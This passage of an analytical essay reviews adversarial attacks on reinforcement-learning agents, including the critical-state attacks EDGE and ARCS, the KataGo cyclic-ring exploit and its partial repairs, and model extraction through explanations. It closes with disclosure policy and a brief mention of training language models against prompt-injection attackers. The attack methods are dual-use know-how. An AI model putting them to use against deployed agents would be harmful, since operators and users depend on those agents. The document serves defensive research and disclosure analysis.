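where $p_l$ is the length of the run as a share of the episode, and $p_d$ is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. If a run covers 5% of an episode and changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log 0.05-\log 0.5$, or about −2.3. An explanation thus counts as faithful if random actions at the steps it names change the result a great deal, and the attack consists of taking random actions at such steps. The attack does add something, since it uses steps learned from old episodes in new ones. But it would be surprising if the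 explanations that did best on this test didn't also produce strong attacks.

### Attackers who control only their own side

A more realistic attacker can't interfere with the victim's controls and has to cause mistakes by playing. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack of this kind called ARCS. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, weights or gradients, but it sees what the victim sees.

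A language model first writes several reward functions for the attacker. In a sumo game, for instance, one might reward the attacker for unbalancing the opponent as well as for winning. Each function is used to train an attacker for a while, another language model picks the best, and the process repeats with those results as feedback.

The attacker then looks for critical states, where a random action by the victim would do it the most harm. It receives an extra reward at those states:

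$$R=(\Delta A-\Delta O)\,c$$

where $\Delta A$ measures how far the attacker's move shifts the victim's next action, $\Delta O$ measures how far it shifts what the victim observes, and $c$ is 1 in a critical state and 0 elsewhere. The reward favours small changes to the scene that provoke large changes in behaviour when a mistake is costly.

Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods in several environments. This is better evidence than EDGE provides that knowing the critical states helps an attacker, because the attacker wins by playing. Finding those states still involves replacing the victim's actions with random ones, so the attacker needs a simulator containing a copy of the victim. The attacker works out the critical states without the developer's help, so a published list of them would save effort but probably wouldn't make a new attack possible.

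Tapley and Weissman (2024) built ARLIN, an open-source toolkit from the American non-profit MITRE, to find weak points in trained agents before deployment. In *Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance*, they acknowledge that the same techniques expose those weak points to adversaries. They demonstrated the danger by using ARLIN's output to lower the performance of a publicly available agent while keeping the attack hard to detect. Attackers can download the toolkit as easily as developers can, but they still need an agent to run it on.

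### Reading the victim's activations in football

The clearest measurement of how much inside access helps an attacker comes from simulated football. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained 20 victim agents, each controlling a team of 11 players. Each victim trained for 50 million time steps, half against a simple rule-based opponent and half against another trained agent. They then trained four kinds of adversary against the fixed victims, also for 50 million steps.

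The black-box adversary saw only the pitch. Another also saw the probabilities the victim gave to its possible actions and its estimate of how well it was doing. A third saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, and a fourth saw all of this. The action probabilities gave the adversary a glimpse of what the victim was about to do. The victim's estimate was useful because the two sides have opposite interests, so that approximately

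$$V_{\text{adversary}}(s)\approx -V_{\text{victim}}(s)$$

An adversary that can read the victim's estimate has much less to learn about which situations are good for itself.

All three adversaries with inside information learned faster than the black-box adversary and finished with better results. The two that saw activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million. These adversaries won by playing football, so the forced actions that spoil the EDGE comparison do not affect this one.

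However, the adversaries used the victims' activations without anyone understanding them. No researcher identified a concept that the victims handled badly, and a published list of weak concepts would not have given the adversaries the victim's activations at every step of the match. To get those in a real contest, an attacker would need the victim's weights and observations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of releasing weights than about the danger of publishing an interpretability study.

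One could test Lovering and colleagues' warning directly by training two groups of attackers against the same agent and telling only one group which concept the agent handles badly. For the Hex agent, the informed group might start its practice games from positions with many dead cells. If it needed far fewer games than the other group to start winning, the warning would be right, and the difference in the number of games would show how much the disclosure helped.

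Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks favour defenders. A developer always has access to its own agent's activations and weights, while an outsider usually doesn't. A company that offers its agent only through an online service can also limit how many games an outsider plays against the agent. So the developer can find a weakness in 5 million steps that an attacker might need 50 million to find, and has time to fix it. They add that auditors may need white-box access for the same reason, though companies may be reluctant to grant it.

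This argument is convincing as long as the weights stay private. Developers sometimes publish them, as KataGo's developers did, and licences for open-source components can oblige a company to release its own code. After that, attackers have the same access as the developer, and there may be many more of them.

The argument also assumes that a developer who finds a weakness sooner can repair it sooner. Casper and colleagues looked for this benefit in a simulated running task by training agents alongside an adversary that disturbed them. Training with a white-box adversary produced no clear improvement over training with a black-box one. They tried this in only one simple environment, so white-box access may still help with repairs in others. For now, the evidence that defenders have an advantage is limited to finding weaknesses.

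### When a probe is a poor guide for an attack

Inside information can also mislead an attacker. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, attacked 24 networks that had learned chess by predicting the next move in game records. The adversary played White, made only legal moves, and succeeded if the network replied with an illegal one. It began each game from one of 1,000 openings from the network's training data.

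One attack used a probe trained to predict the position of every piece from the network's last layer. At each turn, the adversary chose the legal move that made the probe's predictions least accurate. If the network used the same information to choose its replies, moves that caused errors in the probe should also have caused errors in the network's play.

Another attack needed only queries to the network. For each legal move, the adversary ran the network on the resulting game and noted the highest probability the network gave to any illegal reply. It then played the move for which that probability was greatest. As a baseline, a third adversary picked legal moves at random.

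The query attack was always the strongest, usually by a wide margin. Against one network trained on ten million random games, it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 67% for random moves and 54% for the probe attack. The probe attack did worse than random moves against all 12 networks trained on random games. Networks trained on large sets of well-played games were harder to fool, but they became less reliable in unfamiliar positions. After 30 random moves by each side, the query attack fooled one of them 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random moves and 25% for the probe attack.

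Balogh and Jelasity then investigated why the probe was of so little use. For each position, they computed the direction of change in the last layer's activations that would affect the probe, and the direction that would affect the predicted move. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so an attacker could greatly change either the probe's output or the predicted move with hardly any effect on the other.

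Even when the probe attack succeeded, it rarely did so by giving the network a false picture of the board. If it had, the network's illegal reply should have been legal on the board that the probe read. Among the networks trained on the largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies were legal on that board.

These networks learned from game records instead of reward, and the attacks aimed to provoke illegal moves rather than to win. The result still weakens the assumption that an attacker can exploit a concept found by a probe. The concept is useful to an attacker only if the network uses it. Some agents do use such concepts, as the Sokoban experiments showed when changing the activations changed the agent's route. An attacker who has only a list of probe scores can't tell whether an agent uses the concepts on it, and may do better to ignore the list and query the agent.

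### Explanations that give away a model or its data

An attacker can also use explanations to copy a model, which is called model extraction, and then study the copy at leisure. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to steal a model or private data. Thirteen cover model extraction, nine cover attempts to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and four cover attempts to reconstruct private information about a person. One study falls into two of these groups.

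The simplest case shows how much an explanation can reveal. Suppose a model computes a score from its inputs $x$ as

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

and the service explains each score by showing how sensitive it is to each input. Those sensitivities are the gradient of $f$, which is simply $w$. One explanation gives away every weight, although the company has never published the model. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues object to calling all such services black boxes.

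In one study, an attacker copied a small network for recognising handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. Larger models take more explanations to copy. An explanation that tells a loan applicant what income would have been enough reveals a point near the boundary between approval and refusal. With 1,000 explanations of this kind, an attacker built a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. For decision trees, attackers have recovered the exact model.

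Explanations can also reveal private details about the people they concern. If a customer's explanation report leaks, an attacker who has practised on reports of their own can estimate the details the customer submitted. If the model is linear and the scores are exact, the attacker can recover those details without error. Attempts to identify whose data was used to train a model have had mixed success, and in several settings did little better than guessing.

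Oksuz and colleagues warn against attributing all of an attack's success to the explanation. The attack should be compared with one by the same attacker, using the same number of queries but no explanation. Many studies change the attack method as well. Withholding explanations doesn't always protect a model, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct them from the model's answers, much as EDGE reconstructs an agent's decisive moments from its games.

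Very little of this work concerns reinforcement learning. The target models listed in the review include image classifiers, models of tabular data and networks that process graphs, but no reinforcement-learning agents, and the review notes that sequential data have received little attention. A policy network also turns inputs into outputs, so explanations of its decisions could presumably help an attacker copy it in the same way. But an agent acts at every step of an episode, and anyone who can observe both its situations and its actions already has data for training a copy. Explanations may therefore save an attacker less work against a game-playing agent than against a lending model that answers one application at a time.

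## Whether finding a weakness leads to fixing it

Lovering and colleagues treat the danger of exploitation as one more reason to find weak concepts and fix them. This reply works only if finding a weakness tends to lead to a repair, which depends on four conditions:

1. Somebody who is able to repair the agent learns of the weakness.
2. A repair is possible.
3. The repair arrives before attackers do much harm.
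4. The repair covers variants of the weakness, so that attackers can't get around it with a small change.

The Go program KataGo has been attacked and repaired several times, and both the attackers and the defenders published what they did. David Wu released it in 2019, following AlphaZero's design with many improvements. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, and Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

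### A rule that stopped the first attack

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so they started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger versions as the adversary improved.

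The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without tree search, although it was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this adversary. It took one corner of the board and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the stones stay, and an area that contains enemy stones earns no points. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

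Wang and colleagues wrote a rule against this, which let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay in territory it could no longer lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo very little, since the repaired version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits per move.

This repair meets all four conditions. It was possible because the mistake was a single action, passing early, which a programmer could forbid. The repair also covers variants of the attack, because the same rule blocks early passes no matter what induces them.

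### An attack on rings of stones

They then trained a second adversary against the repaired agent. It needed much more training than the first, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

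This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired agent at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 97.3% against the original agent, so the new rule had not caused the weakness. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but even at ten million visits per move it lost 72% of 50 games. Each move at that setting takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

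### Human players learn the trick

Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. They published the attacks with their code and many game records, and gave Wu records to use in training. For a month they also let the public play against the cyclic adversary on a Go server.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic trick from the game records and could carry it out without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

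Other players used the same trick to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, so the trick worked without access to its weights. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises players to start closing in on the program's ring and to ignore many of the moves it makes elsewhere, because it will not defend the ring in time.

This is the evidence that the Hex study lacked. The programs handled one concept badly, a person could describe it in a few sentences, and that description was enough for players to beat the programs. Publication also made a difference, since players had missed the trick for about three years and used it soon after hearing of it. The harm was limited to lost games of Go.

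### Retraining and a retrained attacker

Wu changed KataGo's training because he could not just forbid rings, which are often safe; KataGo's error lies in judging when they aren't. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. Two months later, a comment on *Go has been un-solved* described a dramatic shift in the network's predictions for many of these positions.

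The original cyclic adversary won less and less often as KataGo was retrained. Against a network from May 2023, it won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, this time against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings of stones but slightly differently.

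*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included several of the same researchers, describes attacks on later versions. By then Wu had added positions that online players found, and the share of special games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. A further retrained cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the same adversary won only 27% at 65,536 visits.

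They also found an attack that does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, as if it could capture one in return. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said his best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from similar shapes in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. He said the rule against repetition almost never affects the right move, and he found that the network's predictions for these positions didn't change when he changed the rule.

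In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which builds larger, more oblong rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The table lists the main results.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
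| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows show that retraining protected KataGo against the attacks included in its training but not against close variants. They do not show a trend in its resistance, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo used different amounts of search. Wu knew of the weakness, had the attackers' game records and responded quickly, so neither secrecy nor neglect explains why close variants still worked.

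### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu may have used too little of this training because KataGo mainly has to play normal Go well. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a training scheme that put resistance to attack first. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself until it had learned to beat that adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

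In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it still beat those from earlier rounds. But an adversary trained against the final version, with about a quarter of the computing power used to produce that version, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

A developer's real opponent may know nothing of the earlier rounds. To imitate such an opponent, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from an early one that did not yet use the cyclic attack. The new adversary still discovered a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's computing power.

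The attacks differed in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. To a person these differences are slight and hardly affect how to defend. KataGo apparently learned each version separately, without learning the general idea that a ring can be in danger. Wu's comment makes the differences seem larger. A ring may contain a large eye (a safe empty space), a small one or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and either the ring or the group may be in a race with other groups. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

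### A network that can compare distant points

The type of network may have caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which computes the values for each point on the board mostly from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network learns to count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing information from stone to stone. This method can count correctly for almost every ordinary group but fail when the stones form a ring.

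Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a transformer, a network that can combine information from distant points within one layer. Their Go transformer, trained only by self-play, won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which was not trained against it and loses to amateurs, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

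Convolution is therefore not the cause, or not the only one, though a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the opponent shares the agent's blind spots. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which significantly reduced the cyclic adversary's success, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable in some cyclic positions.

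### What a repair costs the attacker

A repair that attackers can get around may still be worth having if getting around it takes a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computing power for each gain in win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original. They think much more of the same training could plausibly make an attack impractical.

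Results for the nine-round version of KataGo support this only when it searches deeply. The new adversary that beat it at 512 visits won at most 4% of games at 4,096. At 256 visits, however, the adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less time than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unrepaired network.

Training KataGo to resist a known attack took little computing power, but over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. A developer who wants to stay ahead has to do both. Methods that find many different attacks with less computing power would therefore help defenders a great deal, provided defenders use them first.

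Similar cycles occur outside Go. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guaranteed robustness, describes one in image recognition. Training models to resist simple one-step attacks led researchers to develop multi-step attacks. A defence against those followed, and other researchers broke it too.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set attacking and defending programs against each other on a simulated humanoid robot. When the defender limited how fast the robot's reported position could change, a later attack falsified the position slowly enough to stay under the limit. The defence prevented disruption in only 11 of 90 test runs with attacks that disrupt an undefended robot. In another 30 runs, with attacks that are harmless to an undefended robot, the defended robot reached the goal only 14 times. The defence may have interfered with the robot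 or given the attacker something new to exploit.

The most encouraging results come from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained them against automated attackers that plant hostile instructions in the material a model reads. The models' resistance rose almost steadily on tests kept out of training, so what they learned carried over to other attacks. But many attackers settled on a narrow range of tricks, which limits how much a defender can learn from them. Passing a fixed set of unfamiliar tests is also easier than passing the test KataGo failed, in which an attacker keeps training against the finished agent until it finds an attack that works.

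### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's training continues. Its status page lists more than 95 million training games from volunteers and a strong new large network, added in April 2026. In the summer, the project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here*, but gives no results for rings.

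In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. He calls the issue "still unsolved" as a research problem. Some unusual combination of a large enough ring and the groups around it will still fool the network, and nobody knows how to train a network that is reliable in all such positions.

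This is good enough for someone who uses KataGo to review their games, but it would not be if a stranger could profit from every loss. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so how the 2026 networks would do against a newly trained adversary is unknown.

### What interpretability contributed

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's cyclic weakness by training an adversary, and only afterwards studied the network's activations. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring of stones was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in layer 26, mainly in a few channels.

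They then ran the ring position through the original network and one trained on cyclic positions. The activations differed in much the same way, so retraining seems to have made these channels respond to the closed ring more as they would to an open one. Unlike Bush and colleagues with the Sokoban agent, however, Wang and colleagues didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's move changed, so the channels may accompany the mistake without causing it.

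The analysis did not produce a repair, and it could hardly have guided Wu's, because it used a network he had already begun to repair. Developers might one day use such channels to raise an alarm during play or to look for other rings that the network misjudges, but Wang and colleagues leave that to further research.

It was more useful that people could simply recognise the cyclic attack in a game record, because Wu could then write training positions by hand and online players could send him new ones. It also let players beat other Go programs. This matters more to Lovering and colleagues' argument than the layer-26 result does, because their method is designed to find named concepts, and here attackers and the defender were using one at the same time. Attackers could use it the same evening they learned it, while the defender needed months of training and got a partial repair.

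### Using explanations to choose where to retrain

Explanations can also guide repair directly by showing a developer where an agent needs more practice. EDGE's look-up table of corrected moves gained at most 2.9 percentage points. Retraining should do better than a table, because an agent can apply what it learns to states it has not seen.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, first train a second network, called a mask, to find an agent's critical states. At each step the mask either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. It earns

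$$R'=R+\alpha m$$

where $R$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $m$ is 1 if the mask replaced the action and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The mask thus learns to interfere wherever interference does no harm. The states where it leaves the agent alone are the critical ones.

The agent then goes back into training. Some episodes start in a critical state and the rest start in the usual way, so the starting states follow the mixture

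$$\mu(s)=\beta\,d(s)+(1-\beta)\,\rho(s)$$

where $d$ is the distribution of critical states, $\rho$ is the usual distribution and $\beta$ is the share of critical starts. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages it to try something new. Values of $\beta$ of a quarter or a half worked best.

The table gives average scores for a simulated car and for an agent that defends a computer network. Higher scores are better, and the network-defence scores are negative because most of the rewards in that task are penalties.

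| Training | Driving | Network defence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10.30 | −23.64 |
| More ordinary training | 13.37 | −23.58 |
| Earlier method, critical states only | 7.62 | −26.98 |
| RICE with random states | 11.72 | −25.94 |
| RICE with critical states | 17.03 | −20.02 |

The comparison with random states shows how much the explanation contributed, which was a lot in both tasks but much less in some others. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, RICE raised the score from 3,559 to 3,664, and using random states instead raised it to 3,649.

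Starting only from critical states made both agents worse than before the repair. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts to a narrow set of situations and does worse in others. A developer who learns of a weakness and trains the agent only on that weakness could cause the same damage. Wu avoided this danger by keeping the share of special games very small, though that may also be why his repair left so many variants unfixed.

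RICE has limits as a defence. It needs a simulator in which the developer can restart the agent from any state it has visited, and an agent that already reaches most of the good states. Its scores measure how well an agent does its job, not how well it resists an opponent looking for mistakes. The method also improves an attacker's agent as readily as a defender's. One of the test agents disguises malicious software so that a detector misses it, and RICE raised its success rate from 42% to 58%.

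### Putting a safe policy in charge of risky moments

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) repair an agent without retraining it. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They train two estimates, one of future reward and one of the risk of a collision, and draw a graph that groups similar states and shows both estimates for each group. A developer can see from the graph where the agent runs the greatest risks.

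They used the graph first to attack the agent, by forcing harmful actions on it in the riskiest states. When they did this in half of those states, the agent's safety score fell by about 72%. Then they added a shield, which replaces an action $a$ in state $s$ with one from a separate, safer policy whenever

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)>T$$

where $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the estimated risk and $T$ is a threshold set for each task. With the best of the safer policies they tried, the same attack did little damage.

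This is a much larger improvement than EDGE's, but the test was also more favourable. Shefin and colleagues measured the repair under the attack it was built to withstand, which, like EDGE's, forces the agent's actions. They did not train a new attacker against the shielded agent, and without that step KataGo would also have counted as repaired in May 2023.

The shield also acts only when the risk estimate is high. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while its ring of stones was in danger of capture, and a shield with the same blind spot would not have acted. Shefin and colleagues sensibly trained the risk estimate separately from the agent, but a separate estimate can still miss dangers absent from its training data.

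A developer could draw a new graph after the repair to check the agent for further weaknesses, but the graphs may not be accurate enough for this. They correctly predicted 63% of the original agent's actions, but only 34% of the actions of the agent with the best safety policy.

Shefin and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations, in studies with 270 participants. People who saw the combined explanation answered 77% of questions about the repaired agents correctly, compared with 69% for those who saw only the two estimates. But when people had to pick the safer of two agents, one of them repaired with the best policy, 70% chose correctly with the combined explanation and 83% with a plainer graph that omitted the estimates. With 30 people in each group, this difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that a more detailed explanation makes it easier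 to see whether a repair has worked.

### Damage that more training did not undo

All these repairs assume that the agent could act well if it knew how. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attack for which this assumption is false. The attacker removes some of the victim's legal actions at chosen moments. Similar attacks could disable one of a robot's motors or cut off a program's access to a service.

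Most of the experiments use Leduc, a small poker game with six cards, two rounds of betting and three possible actions. A normally trained agent won 0.05 chips per hand on average. When the attacker began removing actions, the agent lost 0.58. Kujur then kept training it under the attack, which should have let it adapt, but its losses grew to 2.65. An agent trained from scratch with the same actions missing lost 2.71.

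Training probably made things worse because, in self-play, the opponent was learning too. An opponent facing a player that can't raise at the decisive moment will learn to exploit this, and the victim can't learn to counter it because the action it needs is no longer available.

Kujur tried two simple defences. Removing actions at random during training reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, but the results varied so much between runs that the benefit is uncertain. Training on a fixed collection of random removals did not help. The attacker does its damage by choosing when to remove actions. In a separate comparison, removing actions in the same number of randomly chosen situations harmed the victim less than half as much. Kujur therefore recommends protecting the agent's options at the few decisions where losing one does the most harm.

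These are small games, and the attacker has unusual control. But the result shows that some weaknesses have to be fixed outside the agent, for example by adding a spare motor or a lock on the control panel. An explanation of the network would be useful if it helped engineers identify which options to protect.

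## Who should be told about a weakness, and when

People who find a weakness in an agent usually have to decide whom to tell before anyone knows how good the repair will be. They can keep quiet, warn the developer in private, or publish. In KataGo's case, publishing the weakness let human players learn the attack and prompted a repair that stopped the original version but not its close variants. The only losses were games of Go. When more is at stake, a small calculation helps show what the choice depends on.

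### A simple model of expected harm

Suppose that

$$\text{expected harm}=p\,T\,L$$

where $p$ is the chance that attackers hold the weakness, $T$ is the number of months until a repair, and $L$ is the loss per month if attackers hold it. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $L=1$.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that attackers know about a weakness if its finder keeps quiet, and a 0.9 chance if the finder publishes it. The developer takes two years to discover and repair the weakness without being told, but only three months under public pressure. A private warning would keep the chance at 0.2 and still lead to a repair in three months, provided that the developer works just as quickly without that pressure.

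| Choice | Chance that attackers hold it | Months until repair | Expected harm | Expected harm over 36 months without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.2 | 24 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Publication | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 32.4 |
| Private warning | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

Publication makes attackers 4.5 times as likely to know about the weakness, so it is better than secrecy only if it makes the repair more than 4.5 times as fast. In this case, the developer would have to finish the repair within about five months. A private warning is better than publication unless the developer then takes more than 13.5 months to repair the weakness, since 0.2 × 13.5 = 2.7.

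Developers may well take that long if nobody is watching, so a finder can set a deadline. Suppose the developer ignores the warning for three months, the finder then publishes, and the repair takes another three. The expected harm is 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3, which is still less than under secrecy.

When no repair comes, publication is by far the worst choice. A private warning is then no better than secrecy if only the developer hears it, but an operator can use a warning even without a repair. If the water company learned of a fault in its pump agent and returned to manual control after a month, the expected harm would be 0.2, plus the loss from doing without the agent.

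Many repairs are partial. If a fraction $r$ of the monthly loss remains after the repair, the expected harm over 36 months is

$$p\,L\,\bigl[T+r\,(36-T)\bigr]$$

If the repair leaves half the loss in place, the total loss is 17.6 with publication, 6.0 with secrecy and 3.9 with a private warning. Publication is better than secrecy only if the repair leaves less than about 8% of the loss. For an agent like KataGo, the quality of the repair may therefore matter more than its speed, although attackers need computing power to find a variant of the attack that still works.

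None of these quantities is well known for learned agents. Researchers can measure how many games or how much computing power an attacker needs to find a weakness, but not how many people are trying. Estimates of repair time are based on very few cases. The monthly loss depends on what the agent is used for, and could be close to zero for a Hex agent that fills dead cells when it has already won.

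The model also assumes that $p$ is fixed, although attackers become more likely to succeed the longer they search, so it understates the risk of long secrecy. It covers only one agent at a time, but several other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness, and a private warning to KataGo's developer would not have reached their developers.

### What computer security learned about secrecy

The debate about disclosure is much older in computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes how this principle grew into a general distrust of systems whose main protection is that outsiders don't know how they work.

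According to the paper, hiding a system can help because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. But relying on secrecy is a mistake, because a leak removes the protection all at once, and fewer outsiders look for flaws while the system is hidden.

A cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's principle because its users need to keep only a short key secret, and they can change the key if it leaks. A trained agent has no such key, since its behaviour depends on all its weights. Replacing them means retraining the agent, which may leave much the same weakness. Attacking the agent before release with full access to its weights is still a good test based on Kerckhoffs's principle, but the principle doesn't cover what developers should publish if the agent fails.

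Security researchers have developed customs for that situation. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and delays publication to allow time for a repair. According to *The Pitfalls*, most of the field prefers some graded process of this kind and believes that publication should come eventually. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and publication warns the people affected and teaches other designers what to avoid.

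The benefits of disclosure depend on what people do with the information. The security expert Bruce Schneier has pointed out that opening software to inspection helps only if somebody studies the code and the developers fix the bugs promptly.

*The Pitfalls* also identifies a problem with no good parallel in security. Many AI systems optimise a measure that stands in for the real goal, and people who know the measure can game it. In reinforcement learning, that measure is the reward. If a video platform published exactly what its recommendation agent is rewarded for, uploaders would make videos to match. But a forum needs to see the reward to judge one of the developers' most important choices. It may be sensible to show the reward to a regulator but not to the uploaders.

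### How often an attacker can try

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire uses these questions to reconcile two seemingly contradictory slogans, the computer experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships."

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
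|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

How well secrecy works depends largely on how often attackers can try. It is a strong defence against a first attack, because the attacker does not know what the defender has hidden. It is much weaker when attackers can easily probe the defences and learn from every failure, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software.

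KataGo is like mass-market software in this respect. Anyone can download it and play against it millions of times at home, and nobody has a list of its users, so publication is the only way to warn them all. The water company's agent is closer to the military case. An outsider could hardly practise an attack on the pumps without someone noticing, and the developer knows whom to warn. Keeping the weakness from the public therefore does little harm, as long as no attacker has obtained a copy of the agent and a simulator to run it in.

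The number of attempts is an imperfect guide to what attackers know. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. For example, years of play had not revealed KataGo's ring weakness to its users. Swire also accepted that hackers may need only good-enough information, since they can keep trying until something works. To the extent that this is true, attackers are more likely to know about the weakness already, and there is less reason to withhold it.

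### Why software is a misleading comparison

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 text generators because it feared they would be misused. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field to demand publication, and two master's students built and released a replica to show that the delay was futile.

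Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn both sides against adopting computer security's conclusions along with its vocabulary. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws on their own.

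In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, which made sense because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does less for security in AI than in software. They are mainly concerned with the misuse of AI that works, as when criminals used it to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. A weakness in an agent is more like a software flaw, because the developer can change the product. But their questions also apply to agents, and the answers are often closer to those for locks than to those for software.

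Whom to tell about a weakness, and when, depends partly on whether a superficial change can remove it or whether it lies in the fundamentals of the system. A single rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, but no such rule can identify when a ring of stones is in danger. The decision also depends on how easily a repair can be distributed to all users. The developer of an online service can replace the agent overnight, while downloaded copies stay unchanged until their users update them.

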